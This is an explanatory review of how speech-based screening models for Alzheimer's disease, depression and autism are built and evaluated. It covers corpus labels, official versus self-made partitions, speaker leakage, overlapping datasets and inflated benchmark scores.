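# Cross-corpus evaluation of speech-based screening for Alzheimer's disease, depression and autism

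## How speech screening models are built and tested

Speech-based screening uses voice recordings to find people who may have a medical condition. The speaker describes a picture, answers an interviewer's questions or repeats sentences. A computer model then uses the recording, its transcript or both to estimate how likely the speaker is to have the condition. Researchers have built such models for conditions including Alzheimer's disease, depression and autism. The best models correctly classify more than 90% of test recordings in some collections.

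Nearly all of this work uses corpora, which are collections of recordings gathered under one protocol, with a reference label for each speaker. The label is a diagnosis or a questionnaire result. Researchers train a model to predict the label and score its predictions against it. Corpora differ in language, speaking task, equipment and diagnostic method, and research groups divide them and score their models in different ways. In *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) concluded that fair comparison of methods had become nearly impossible. In response, they introduced FEND, a benchmark (a fixed set of tests run under the same conditions for every model) covering thirteen corpora in English, Chinese, Greek, French and Dutch.

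### Screening and diagnosis

Screening looks for apparently healthy people who have a raised chance of a disease. The British health service's guide, *NHS screening explained*, compares it to a sieve. Most people pass through, and those who remain are offered further investigation. Some of those who remain do not have the condition (false positives), and some who pass through do have it (false negatives).

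Diagnosis follows screening and uses other methods. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which advises on preventive care, states in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) that a positive screen for dementia should lead to further tests, which can include blood tests, scans and a neuropsychological evaluation. There is no blood test for autism, and specialists diagnose it from a child's behaviour and developmental history. The CDC, the US public health agency, warns parents in *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder* that a brief screening tool does not provide a diagnosis.

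The error rates of existing screening questionnaires and short cognitive tests are the obvious benchmark for a speech model. The PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, correctly identifies 85% of people with major depression and 85% of people without it at the standard cutoff of 10 points, judged against an interview. USPSTF's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) reports these figures from 47 studies with 11,234 participants. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, correctly identifies 89% of people with dementia and 90% of people without it at cutoffs of 23 or 24.

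A screening test with low error rates may still not be worth using. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening adults for depression, but in 2020 it found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older adults for cognitive impairment, and it is now updating that judgement. It found one trial of such screening, in which 66% of participants who screened positive refused the diagnostic assessment.

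### What changes in speech

Saeedi, Hetjens and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic Speech Analysis in Alzheimer’s Disease*, pooled eleven studies with 386 Alzheimer's patients and 614 healthy controls. The patients spoke and articulated more slowly, their uninterrupted stretches of speech were 0.57 seconds shorter on average, and their voices had more breaks, though no single measure was based on more than four studies. The evidence on pauses is less settled. The review *Noninvasive automatic detection of Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech* lists longer pauses among the signs of the disease, but Saeedi and colleagues found no significant difference in mean pause length, and the studies they pooled defined a pause in different ways. Patients also produce fewer words and leave out relevant information, and *Lexical-semantic properties of verbs and nouns used in conversation* notes that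 researchers have described their talk as vague or empty.

For depression, *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) found fairly consistent signs across 56 studies, including slower, quieter and flatter speech, more or longer pauses, and more negative wording. It also lists lower pitch, but the evidence for that is weaker. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* pooled six studies and found an average pitch difference of 1.82 hertz, which could easily be due to chance.

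Of the three conditions, autism has the least clear speech pattern. Dong and colleagues describe autistic speech as monotonous, but *Overlap and Differences of Autism and ADHD* found that autistic children had more variable pitch and higher, louder and breathier voices, all by small amounts. The meta-analysis *Can Natural Speech Prosody Distinguish Autism Spectrum Disorders?* calls the findings on autistic prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) strikingly inconsistent.

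Several of these signs are shared by more than one illness. Slow speech with long pauses is listed for both Alzheimer's disease and depression, and Saeedi and colleagues point out that Parkinson's disease can slow speech too. A model trained only on speech from Alzheimer's patients and healthy volunteers has no examples from which to learn how these illnesses differ.

### From a recording to a yes or no

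FEND's processing chain is typical of current systems. The input might be a recording of an older person describing the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing of a kitchen scene that clinicians use to elicit speech. A speech recogniser first transcribes the audio; Dong and colleagues used Whisper-Large, and SenseVoice for Chinese. Automatic recognisers tend to drop fillers such as "uh" and "um", even though patients with Alzheimer's disease may say "uh" more often and "um" less often than healthy speakers.

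The audio and the transcript then go to foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on general speech or text. One of the speech models in FEND is WavLM-Large, which has 317 million parameters. Its developers added noise to roughly 95,000 hours of ordinary speech, hid stretches of the signal, and trained the model to predict the hidden parts. The five Alzheimer's corpora in FEND total only 33 hours. Researchers use foundation models because no clinical corpus is large enough to train a model on the general patterns of speech.

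The output of a foundation model is a representation, or embedding: a long list of numbers that describes the recording. Dong and colleagues kept the foundation models frozen, meaning that they left the pre-trained parameters untouched, and trained only a small classifier on top. In their notation,

e = F(D; θ_frozen)  and  y = MLP(e; θ_trainable),

where D is the recording or transcript, F the foundation model, e the embedding and y the prediction. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, here with an input layer, one hidden layer of 256 units and an output layer. For systems that use both sound and text, a fusion module takes the place of the simple classifier and combines the two embeddings before making a prediction.

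Even a small network of this shape has about 263,000 adjustable weights when the embedding has 1,024 numbers, and ADReSS, one of the Alzheimer's corpora, has only 108 training recordings. Logistic regression would need 1,025 weights, one for each number in the embedding plus an intercept. *LSEAD* (2026), a screening framework that feeds language-model embeddings to several classifiers, found that its neural network did not beat the simpler methods and attributed this partly to the small sample.

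Dong and colleagues also trained every classifier with the same settings, so that differences in score would reflect the foundation models and not the tuning. But settings that suit one foundation model may lower another's score, so FEND does not show the best score each could reach.

The classifier outputs a risk score, typically between 0 and 1. To turn that score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold, just as the makers of a questionnaire choose a cutoff. Lowering the threshold catches more people who have the condition but also flags more people who do not. The same trained model can therefore have different rates of missed cases and false alarms, depending on the threshold.

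### Training, validation and test sets

A model can score perfectly on the recordings it was trained on and still be useless on new ones, so researchers divide a corpus into separate sets. They use the training set to adjust the classifier's weights, and the validation set, also called the development set, to choose settings, select a foundation model and decide when to stop training. They use the test set only after making these choices. If a team tries twenty models on the test set and reports the best, it has in effect used the test set as a validation set, and the reported score will probably overstate how well that model performs on new recordings. Nine of FEND's thirteen corpora have no validation set.

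The makers of some corpora publish an official partition into training and test data so that every research group can use the same one. For other corpora, researchers make their own. When a corpus is small, they often use cross-validation instead. They divide the corpus into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat this until they have tested on every part, and average the results.

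No speaker in the test set should appear in the training set, however the data are divided. An embedding of a voice carries the speaker's identity along with any trace of illness. If one recording of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier can get the second one right by matching the voice, without having learned anything about the disease. This problem, called speaker leakage, is easy to introduce because many corpora hold several recordings per person, so splitting them at random by recording puts the same people in both sets. The PITT corpus of Alzheimer's speech, for example, has 549 recordings from 292 speakers, and the French autism corpus CPSD has 2,542 from 99 children.

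Clinical corpora are small by the standards of machine learning. Those in FEND range from 52 to 961 speakers, and the smallest test set has 16 recordings. The studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed had a median of 104 participants. Every speaker needs a reference label, and a good one may take a specialist hours to produce. Quicker labels have errors of their own. For example, a model that perfectly reproduces a questionnaire score also reproduces the questionnaire's mistakes. A clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease can also be wrong, since some people who receive one show no sign of the disease in biological tests.

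Pooling data across hospitals would help, but recordings are hard to share. A voice can identify a speaker even after the name is removed from the file, and interviews about mood or memory are full of private detail. Privacy restrictions can limit access even to public material. Dong and colleagues could obtain only 861 of the video blogs in D-VLOG because of them.

### Tests inside one corpus and across corpora

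When the training and test sets come from the same corpus, the speakers in the test set are new, but almost everything else is the same, including the task, the language and usually the recording method. If the patients were recorded in a clinic with a humming ventilator and the controls in a quiet office, the hum would predict the label in both sets, and a classifier that relied on it would score well. A cue that predicts the label in one corpus without being a sign of the condition is called a shortcut. A test within the corpus cannot expose it, even if no speaker appears in both sets.

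A cross-corpus test can show whether a model relies on a background hum that occurs mainly in one group's recordings. Researchers train the model on one or more corpora and test it on a different one, where the hum is absent or equally common among patients and controls. In the leave-one-corpus-out version, they hold out each corpus in turn and train on all the others. The training and test corpora must not share any recordings.

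A model that learned genuine signs of dementia in English could still fail in Greek, so a drop in score on the second corpus does not prove that the model relied on a shortcut. Several things change at once between corpora, and *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three kinds. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as a different microphone or language. Label shift is a change in the proportion of patients. Concept shift is a change in the link between speech and label, for instance because the second clinic diagnoses by other criteria or sees patients at an earlier stage.

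It also matters whether the developers used any data from the second corpus. Huang and colleagues use the term domain adaptation when developers used such data, even if only unlabelled recordings, and domain generalization when they used none. Domain generalization is the harder test and more closely resembles a clinic's use of a finished product. Few studies attempt either. Of the 68 studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, two tested their findings on an independent sample or another dataset.

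### Counting right and wrong answers

Every yes-or-no prediction falls into one of four cells:

| | Reference label: has the condition | Reference label: does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model says yes** | True positive | False positive |
| **Model says no** | False negative | True negative |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity the share of people without it whom the model clears. The headline measures in the literature combine the cells in different ways:

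- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly; Dong and colleagues, like some other speech researchers, call it weighted accuracy (WA).
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, also known as unweighted accuracy (UA) or unweighted average recall (UAR).
- F1 combines, for one class, the share of the model's picks that are right with the share of that class that it finds; weighted F1 averages the classes in proportion to their size, and macro F1 gives them equal weight.
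- AUC is the probability that a random person with the condition gets a higher risk score than a random person without it, so that 0.5 is chance and no threshold is needed.

Suppose one paper reports 85% and another 90%. These figures show that the second model is better only if both papers use the same measure and the same kind of label on the same test speakers. None of those speakers can have been in either training set, and neither team can have chosen its model by looking at the test scores. The gap must also be larger than chance would plausibly produce. On the 48 test recordings of ADReSS, 85% is 41 correct answers and 90% is 43, a difference of two people. The extra correct answers must also come from the speakers' condition rather than from background noise such as a ventilator, which a comparison within a single corpus cannot establish.

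## What the corpora contain and which of them share recordings

The Pitt corpus is the main source of recordings for research on speech in Alzheimer's disease. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh recorded older people once a year as part of a larger study of dementia. TalkBank, the online archive that distributes the recordings, lists 104 controls, 208 people with dementia and 85 people whose diagnosis is unknown. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) counted 543 papers that had cited the corpus.

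Since 2020, a group led from the University of Edinburgh has organised four challenges in which teams compete on the same data: ADReSS, ADReSSo, ADReSS-M and TAUKADIAL. Other groups have recorded dementia patients in Mandarin, Spanish and German, and there are separate corpora for depression and autism. Some corpora that look independent contain recordings of the same people.

### What the labels mean

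The dementia group in Pitt includes people with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease and people with other dementias. Liu and colleagues count 306 Alzheimer's and 243 control recordings among the picture descriptions. *MultiConAD* (Shakeri, Farmanbar and Balog, 2025), a collection of sixteen dementia corpora, lists only 255 Alzheimer's recordings from the same task and another 42 under mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline in memory or thinking that leaves a person able to live independently. FEND's total for Pitt is 549, or 306 plus 243, so its Alzheimer's class probably includes MCI and other diagnoses.

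A diagnosis can also be inconsistent with a test score. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 54 patients in the ADReSS training set had an average Mini-Mental State score of 17 out of 30, although one of them scored 30.

*An overview of the ADReSS-M Signal Processing Grand Challenge*, by Luz, Haider and colleagues, defines the task as distinguishing people with normal cognition from a single group of people with Alzheimer's disease or MCI. TAUKADIAL has no dementia class, only MCI and normal cognition. A model may do well on ADReSS and badly on TAUKADIAL simply because the TAUKADIAL task is harder.

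Even within TAUKADIAL, the definition of MCI depends on the speaker's language (Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English*). For the English speakers, a neuropsychologist looked for self-reported decline, a measured memory impairment and preserved independence. For the Mandarin speakers, the diagnosis also required a brain scan showing shrinkage in regions linked to Alzheimer's disease. Mini-Mental State scores vary more among the Mandarin speakers (standard deviation 4.11) than among the English speakers (1.27). A later study of the same data, *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025), describes the labels as based on Mini-Mental State scores, which contradicts the organisers' account.

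The German PARLO corpus has the best-supported labels of the dementia corpora compared here. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (*The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, 2026) required patients to have an established Alzheimer's diagnosis to enter the study, and they provide spinal-fluid and brain-scan measurements. This reduces the risk that a patient labelled as having Alzheimer's actually has a different illness.

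The Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which follows people who left high school in 1957, has no dementia diagnoses. Shakeri and colleagues instead labeled participants by how many animals or foods they could name in a minute, with a cutoff between 12 and 16 words depending on age. This produced 263 "Alzheimer's" cases, about half of the 512 in their English training data. A model trained on these cases is partly learning to predict a low score on another speaking test.

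Depression labels vary just as much. DAIC-WOZ, a corpus of English interviews, includes scores on the PHQ-8, an eight-question version of the PHQ-9. In its extension, E-DAIC, a score of 10 or more counts as depression, and 66 of 275 participants meet that threshold, according to figures in *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026). Clinicians diagnosed the depressed speakers in the Italian corpus Androids using the DSM-5, the standard manual of psychiatry, according to *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026).

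Someone who scores 10 on the PHQ-8 may never have seen a psychiatrist, and a patient whose treatment is working may score below 10. Watawana and colleagues also had to correct labels that contradicted the scores of several E-DAIC participants. The Chinese corpus EATD uses a different questionnaire, and the labels in D-VLOG apply to video blogs rather than to people whom a clinician had examined.

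The PARLO study excluded people with clinical signs of depression, and the English half of TAUKADIAL excluded people who reported a major psychiatric disorder. Researchers therefore cannot use either corpus to test whether a model confuses cognitive impairment with depression.

### Speaking tasks, ages and equipment

Most of the Alzheimer's corpora use picture description, but the pictures differ. Speakers in Pitt, ADReSS and ADReSSo, and the English speakers in ADReSS-M, describe the Cookie Theft picture, which shows a kitchen scene. The Greek speakers in ADReSS-M describe a picture of a lion eating beside a cub. TAUKADIAL has three pictures for each language, and the Mandarin set depicts Taiwanese culture. A text model that has learned which kitchen details patients leave out cannot apply that knowledge to descriptions of the lion picture.

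Pitt also contains tests of word fluency, story recall and sentence construction, but only the dementia group took them. A model trained on all the Pitt recordings can therefore identify dementia patients by which test they are taking. Dong and colleagues avoided this by using only the picture descriptions.

Reading aloud leaves speakers little choice of words. *VoxCog* (2026) describes the Spanish Ivanova corpus, in which 361 people read the opening sentences of *Don Quixote*. Their transcripts can show reading errors but not the vague wording found in the conversation of Alzheimer's patients. The French autism corpus CPSD, used in the ComParE 2013 speech challenge, has a similar limit because the children imitate sentences. The Dutch autism corpus from the ASDBank archive contains spontaneous speech, so the two autism corpora differ in task as well as language.

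PARLO allows a cleaner comparison of tasks, since the same people attempted eight of them:

- They read a story aloud and later retold it.
- They described a mountain scene and later described it again from memory.
- They named drawings of objects, and as many animals as they could in a minute.
- They repeated each of two invented words, "pataka" and "sischafu", for ten seconds.

Of the 208 participants, 171 have usable recordings for every task.

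The depression corpora usually record interviews. In DAIC-WOZ, a person in another room controls the interviewer, an animated figure called Ellie who draws on 191 fixed prompts. Watawana and colleagues found that these prompts can themselves help a model guess the label. In Androids, a human interviewer says as little as possible, and participants also read a short story.

The average recording lasts about 16 minutes in DAIC-WOZ, 75 seconds in ADReSS, 48 seconds in EATD and 1.5 seconds in CPSD, based on the hours that Dong and colleagues list.

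Age, language and condition are also hard to separate. FEND's autism corpora all contain children, its depression corpora all contain adults, and its Alzheimer's corpora all contain older people. Its only French and Dutch speakers are in the autism corpora. If scores are lower for autism, the cause could be the condition, the speakers' age, the language or the small amount of speech.

Age can even predict the label within a corpus. In the Greek test set of ADReSS-M, female patients are on average six years older than female controls, and male patients nine years older than male controls. A model that responds to signs of ageing in the voice would gain accuracy from this age difference without detecting dementia. In ADReSS, by contrast, the organisers matched patients and controls exactly by sex and five-year age band.

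Recording equipment and file formats also differ. For TAUKADIAL, assessors recorded the English speakers over video calls, while the Mandarin speakers in Taiwan sat in front of a digital recorder, so a drop in score between the two languages could come from the change of equipment. The English recordings in ADReSS-M are compressed MP3 files, and the Greek ones are uncompressed. The PARLO team used the same iPad model in all nine clinics. The original Pitt recordings contain background noise, but TalkBank now distributes versions with the noise removed, so two papers on "Pitt" may have used different sound files.

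### The corpora side by side

The table counts people where possible. A dash means that the main source does not give the detail, and "AD" stands for Alzheimer's disease.

| Corpus and language | Speakers | Speaking task | Reference label | Recording conditions | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt (English) | 208 dementia, 104 controls, 85 unknown | Cookie Theft picture; further tasks for patients only | Diagnosis of AD or another dementia | Yearly sessions; noise removed from current files | TalkBank |
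| ADReSS (English) | 78 AD, 78 controls | Cookie Theft picture | AD diagnosis | Noise removed, volume evened out | Luz and colleagues (2020) |
| ADReSSo (English) | 122 AD, 115 controls | Cookie Theft picture | AD diagnosis | Noise removed, volume evened out | Liu and colleagues |
| ADReSS-M (English and Greek) | English: 237 recordings; Greek test set: 22 patients, 24 controls | Cookie Theft picture; lion picture | AD or MCI | MP3 for English, uncompressed for Greek | Luz and colleagues (overview) |
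| TAUKADIAL (English and Mandarin) | 95 MCI, 74 controls | Three pictures per person | MCI | Video call; digital recorder | Luz and colleagues (2024), Shakeri and colleagues |
| NCMMSC 2021 (Mandarin) | 26 AD, 44 controls, and an MCI group | Picture, word fluency, conversation | AD or MCI | — | *VoxCog* |
| Ivanova (Spanish) | 74 AD, 90 MCI, 197 controls | Reading aloud | AD or MCI | — | *VoxCog* |
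| PARLO (German) | 66 dementia, 59 MCI, 83 controls | Eight tasks | AD diagnosis with biological measurements | Same iPad model, quiet room | Braun and colleagues |
| DAIC-WOZ (English) | 189, balance not given | Interview with human-controlled figure | PHQ-8 | Both voices recorded | Watawana and colleagues |
| E-DAIC (English) | 66 depressed, 209 not | Interview | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Both voices recorded | Jouaiti and Ma |
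| Androids (Italian) | 64 depressed, 52 controls | Interview and reading | Clinical diagnosis | Laptop microphones | Watawana and colleagues |
| D-VLOG (English) | 961 listed, balance not given | Video blog | Label given to the video | Online video | Dong and colleagues |
| EATD (Chinese) | 162, balance not given | Interview | Another questionnaire | — | Dong and colleagues |
| MODMA (Chinese) | 52, balance not given | — | Depression, criteria not given | — | Dong and colleagues |
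| CMDC (Chinese) | 78, balance not given | — | Depression, criteria not given | — | Dong and colleagues |
| CPSD (French) | 99 children, balance not given | Imitated sentences | Autism, criteria not given | — | Dong and colleagues |
| ASDBank (Dutch) | 84 children, balance not given | Spontaneous speech | Autism, criteria not given | — | Dong and colleagues |

Published counts often disagree, sometimes because one paper counts people and another counts recordings. Dong and colleagues list 508 speakers for TAUKADIAL, but the organisers report 507 recordings with three from each person, so there are 169 people. The test set of 120 recordings therefore comes from 40 people, and errors on three recordings of the same voice are unlikely to be independent. For NCMMSC 2021, Shakeri and colleagues give 79 people with Alzheimer's disease and 108 controls, while *VoxCog* gives 26 and 44. The larger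 figures may be counts of recordings.

Other discrepancies have no obvious explanation. FEND lists 387 E-DAIC interviews, including 168 in the test set, while Watawana and colleagues list 275, including 56 in the test set, as do Jouaiti and Ma. In Dong and colleagues' table, the D-VLOG training, validation and test sets add up to 100 more videos than the researchers could obtain.

Some corpus names are also ambiguous. Jouaiti and Ma call their 275-interview corpus "Extended DAIC" in one place and "DAIC-WOZ" in another. Shakeri and colleagues describe two corpora called Lu, one in English and one in Mandarin. A reader who matches scores by corpus name alone could compare results from different sets of people.

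### Which corpora share recordings

The diagram shows the known and probable family relationships.

```
Pitt (English)
├── ADReSS
├── ADReSSo
├── ADReSS-M, English training set (probably the ADReSSo recordings)
└── DementiaBankHindi (translated transcripts)

University of Delaware study (English)
├── TAUKADIAL, English half
└── Delaware corpus (overlap likely)

Chou corpus (Mandarin)
└── TAUKADIAL, Mandarin half

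DAIC-WOZ (English)
└── E-DAIC (number of shared interviews unclear)
```

ADReSS is a curated subset of Pitt (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2021). Liu and colleagues say that the organisers also made ADReSSo from Pitt recordings.

ADReSS and ADReSSo must also share many speakers with each other, at least among the controls. TalkBank lists 104 controls in Pitt, and ADReSS uses 78, which leaves 26. ADReSSo has 115 control recordings. If none came from the ADReSS controls, those 26 people would have to supply more than four recordings each on average, but *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers prepared the data to avoid repeated speakers. Because 115 is also more than 104, either some controls appear more than once or some came from outside the group that TalkBank counts.

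The organisers' descriptions of ADReSS-M do not name the corpus its English recordings came from. But the training set has 237 recordings of Cookie Theft picture descriptions, including 115 from controls, and both numbers match ADReSSo. The organisers most likely reused all of ADReSSo, including its test set, for training. The patient numbers neither confirm this nor rule it out, because the table in the overview adds up to only 225 English speakers, 12 fewer than the stated total.

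The organisers told entrants on the challenge website, *ADReSS-M 2023*, not to train on other data from DementiaBank, the part of TalkBank that holds Pitt, because the challenge set might contain some of the same files. Shakeri and colleagues followed this advice and included only the Greek test recordings in their collection.

Shared recordings greatly reduce the amount of independent evidence. Dong and colleagues' table lists 1,474 speakers across the five Alzheimer's corpora in FEND. If all the English recordings in the three ADReSS sets come from Pitt, the number of different speakers is about 500: 292 in Pitt, 46 Greek speakers and 169 in TAUKADIAL. In that case, good results on Pitt, ADReSS and ADReSSo would largely repeat results from the same group of Americans describing the same picture.

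Overlap can also spoil a cross-corpus test. If researchers train a model on all of Pitt and test it on ADReSS, the training data will include every test speaker, probably in the same session with different sound processing. The researchers would need to remove every session from every shared speaker from the training data, not just the duplicate files, because Pitt has nearly two picture descriptions per person on average, recorded in different years. If other sessions remained, a speech model could still recognise the voice, and a text model could recognise a person's habitual way of describing the scene.

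Both halves of TAUKADIAL may overlap with other corpora. *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks* (2026) identifies the Mandarin half as the Chou corpus, so results on "Chou" and on Mandarin TAUKADIAL concern the same speakers. The English half comes from a University of Delaware study. DementiaBank also holds a Delaware corpus of people with MCI and healthy adults, and MultiConAD includes both this corpus and TAUKADIAL as separate datasets. If the two share speakers, the same person could be in both the training and test data of MultiConAD.

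Watawana and colleagues call E-DAIC an extension of DAIC-WOZ. If it contains all 189 of the original interviews, only 86 of its interviews are new, and at least 133 of the originals must be in its training and development sets, because the test set holds only 56. However, they also describe the E-DAIC interviewer as fully automatic, which cannot be true of interviews in which a person controlled Ellie. Jouaiti and Ma mention both human and virtual interviewers. Researchers should match the session numbers before training on one of these corpora and testing on the other.

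The same caution applies to PARLO, even though its full description appeared only in 2026. Braun and colleagues list three earlier studies that used parts of the corpus, so new results on PARLO that agree with those studies would not independently confirm them.

### Translated transcripts

Some researchers have extended their data to other languages by translating transcripts. *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (2026) lists a Hindi dataset, DementiaBankHindi, with 168 patients and 98 controls. Three fluent Hindi speakers made it by translating Pitt transcripts by hand, so it contains no Hindi speech and no new patients, diagnoses or picture descriptions.

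These transcripts can test whether the content of an English description still separates patients from controls after translation into Hindi. A good score on them does not show that a model can detect Alzheimer's disease in Hindi speakers. No patient spoke Hindi, so signs of the disease specific to Hindi cannot appear. The translators chose the Hindi words and grammar, and a healthy translator may repair an unfinished sentence or replace a vague expression with a precise one.

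Translated transcripts also create speaker leakage that is easy to miss. Many multilingual text models give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. If a patient's English transcript is in the training set and the Hindi version is in the test set, the classifier may match the Hindi version to the English one. All versions of a transcript should therefore stay in the same set.

Shakeri and colleagues instead used GPT-4 to translate transcripts from Spanish, Chinese and Greek speakers into English so that one model could handle all of the text. The translations add new speakers to the English data, but each transcript and its translation come from the same person. Compared with training on each language alone, training on the pooled English text raised the best accuracy in distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from controls for Chinese (83% to 90%) but lowered it for Greek (78% to 70%).

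## Scores on official and self-made partitions

Most official partitions in this field come from challenges. The organisers release a labelled training set, withhold the test labels and announce in advance how they will rank the teams. FEND uses official partitions for at least eight of its thirteen corpora and its own partitions for Pitt, MODMA, CMDC and ASDBank.

### How challenge organisers divided the data

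The oldest official partition in FEND belongs to CPSD, the French corpus in which children imitate sentences. *The INTERSPEECH 2013 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl et al., 2013) divided the 99 children into training, development and test groups, balanced the groups by age and sex, and put no child in more than one. Teams never saw the test labels and could upload only five sets of test predictions. The organisers ranked teams by balanced accuracy because 65% of the recordings come from typically developing children, and a model that labelled every child typical would therefore reach 65% accuracy.

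The other class in this task, "atypically developing", is broader than autism. Thirteen of its 35 children have a specific language impairment such as dysphasia. The organisers' baseline model reached a balanced accuracy of 90.7% on the test set when separating typical from atypical children, but 67.1% when choosing among four diagnostic groups. High scores on the two-class task are therefore weak evidence that a model can tell autism from other conditions that affect speech.

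DAIC-WOZ became a standard corpus through AVEC, a yearly challenge on recognising emotion and health from recordings. The official partition of DAIC-WOZ has 107 interviews for training, 35 for validation and 47 for testing. *AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016) ranked teams by the mean of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed classes.

The extended corpus, E-DAIC, followed three years later. In *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019) divided its 275 participants into training, validation and test groups of 163, 56 and 56, with a similar spread of age, sex and PHQ-8 scores. Labels were again hidden and teams were limited to five trials, but the ranking now depended on how closely predicted PHQ-8 scores followed the real ones, rather than on a yes-or-no answer. By design, software alone ran the animated interviewer in every test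 interview, whereas a person controlled it in some of the training and validation interviews.

The Edinburgh-led Alzheimer's challenges put more effort into matching patients with controls. In ADReSS, patients and controls match exactly by sex and five-year age band within both the 108 training recordings and the 48 test recordings. For ADReSSo, Luz and colleagues used age and sex to estimate each person's probability of being a patient (the propensity score), then selected patients and controls with similar scores. They assigned 70% of the recordings to training and 30% to testing while preserving the match. TAUKADIAL uses the same kind of matching, and its training and test recordings come from different people.

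Matching patients and controls by age and sex stops a model from scoring well by guessing either one. It doesn't remove differences in recording quality, which the organisers tried to reduce by cleaning the audio. In ADReSS-M, the organisers matched only the English training set, so the age gap between Greek patients and controls remained in the test set.

Luz, Haider and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, added a rule that each ADReSS-M team had to submit all its entries (up to five sets of predictions) together, so no team could use the score of one attempt to improve the next. The organisers ranked ADReSS-M entries by accuracy and TAUKADIAL entries by balanced accuracy.

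### What shared test sets made comparable

Before ADReSS, researchers had reported accuracies between 64% and 82% on the Pitt corpus. Luz and colleagues pointed out that these studies had used unbalanced data and had not fully separated the speakers in the training and test sets. It was therefore impossible to tell how much of the difference in accuracy came from the models.

ADReSS tested 34 teams' systems on the same 48 speakers, so easier recordings or healthier patients cannot explain differences in score. The organisers' baseline, which used manual transcripts, classified 36 of those speakers correctly (75%), and the best entry classified 43 (89.6%).

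The 2013 baseline for CPSD, a simple linear classifier using 6,373 standard acoustic measurements, scored 92.8% on the development set and 90.7% on the test set. Of the fifteen speech foundation models in FEND, only WavLM-Large (94.2%) and Emotion2vec (93.3%) have a balanced accuracy above both figures. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because its developers tuned one setting and added the development data to the training data before the final test, while Dong and colleagues tuned nothing.

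Cross-validation can also be unreliable on small corpora, as results on official test sets show. In ADReSSo, a decision tree using acoustic features had an accuracy of 78.9% in cross-validation on the training set but 60.6% on the test set. In TAUKADIAL, the combination of features that scored best in the organisers' cross-validation had a balanced accuracy of 66.2% there and 53.3% on the test set. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* notes the same pattern in four earlier studies of TAUKADIAL, whose scores were higher in cross-validation but below 60% on the test set.

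Many researchers do not use the official partitions. *Segment-Level Mandarin Chinese Speech-Based Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026) merges the Mandarin training and test sets of TAUKADIAL and uses ten-fold cross-validation on the combined data. *An Ambient Intelligence-based Approach For Longitudinal Monitoring* (2023) randomly splits 182 of the DAIC-WOZ participants and tests on 18 of them. Jouaiti and Ma replace the E-DAIC partition with an 80:20 split in which no speaker appears in both sets.

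There can be good reasons to use a self-made partition. Jouaiti and Ma wanted one procedure for five corpora, and cross-validation uses every recording of a scarce corpus for testing. But scores on a self-made partition cannot be ranked against challenge results, and on TAUKADIAL the gap between cross-validation and official test scores can exceed ten points.

Results from different groups are not directly comparable when a corpus has no official partition. For MODMA, a Chinese depression corpus of 52 people, Dong and colleagues used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction* (2025) randomly splits the same corpus into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 3:1:1, which leaves about ten people for testing.

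### What years of reuse undo

The ADReSS organisers' own results show how much a score can rise when researchers choose a model by its test results. Luz and colleagues tried 25 combinations of acoustic features and classifiers, and chose their baseline by cross-validation on the training set. It scored 62.5% on the test set. If they had chosen by test score instead, they would have reported 72.9%, from a combination that had scored below chance in cross-validation, at 47.2%.

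The published baseline for TAUKADIAL appears to be partly due to this effect. Its balanced accuracy of 59.2% is the highest of seven feature combinations on the test set, but the same combination scored lowest in cross-validation, at 50.9%. Luz and colleagues give a confidence interval of 50.2% to 68.7% for the test score, which barely excludes the 50% expected from guessing.

During a challenge, hidden labels and a limit of five attempts leave little room to fit methods to the test set. Neither safeguard lasts once the labels circulate. *Comparing Natural Language Processing Techniques for Alzheimer's Dementia Prediction in Spontaneous Speech* (2020) could describe the 48 ADReSS test samples as unseen. *Beyond surface form* (2025) still uses ADReSS because so many earlier results exist for comparison. By then, any team could look up which methods had done well on those 48 people and start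 from those methods.

If twenty models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make unrelated errors, the best score among them on 48 recordings will be about 90% on average. Chance also raises the best published score of real models, but by less, because they share many of their errors.

Researchers may also disregard the official measure. *Affect Recognition in Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2023) reports that AVEC participants and later researchers mostly optimised the F1 score of the depressed class alone. The organisers' video baseline had an F1 of 0.58 for that class and 0.85 for the other, which gives 0.72 on the official measure, the mean of the two.

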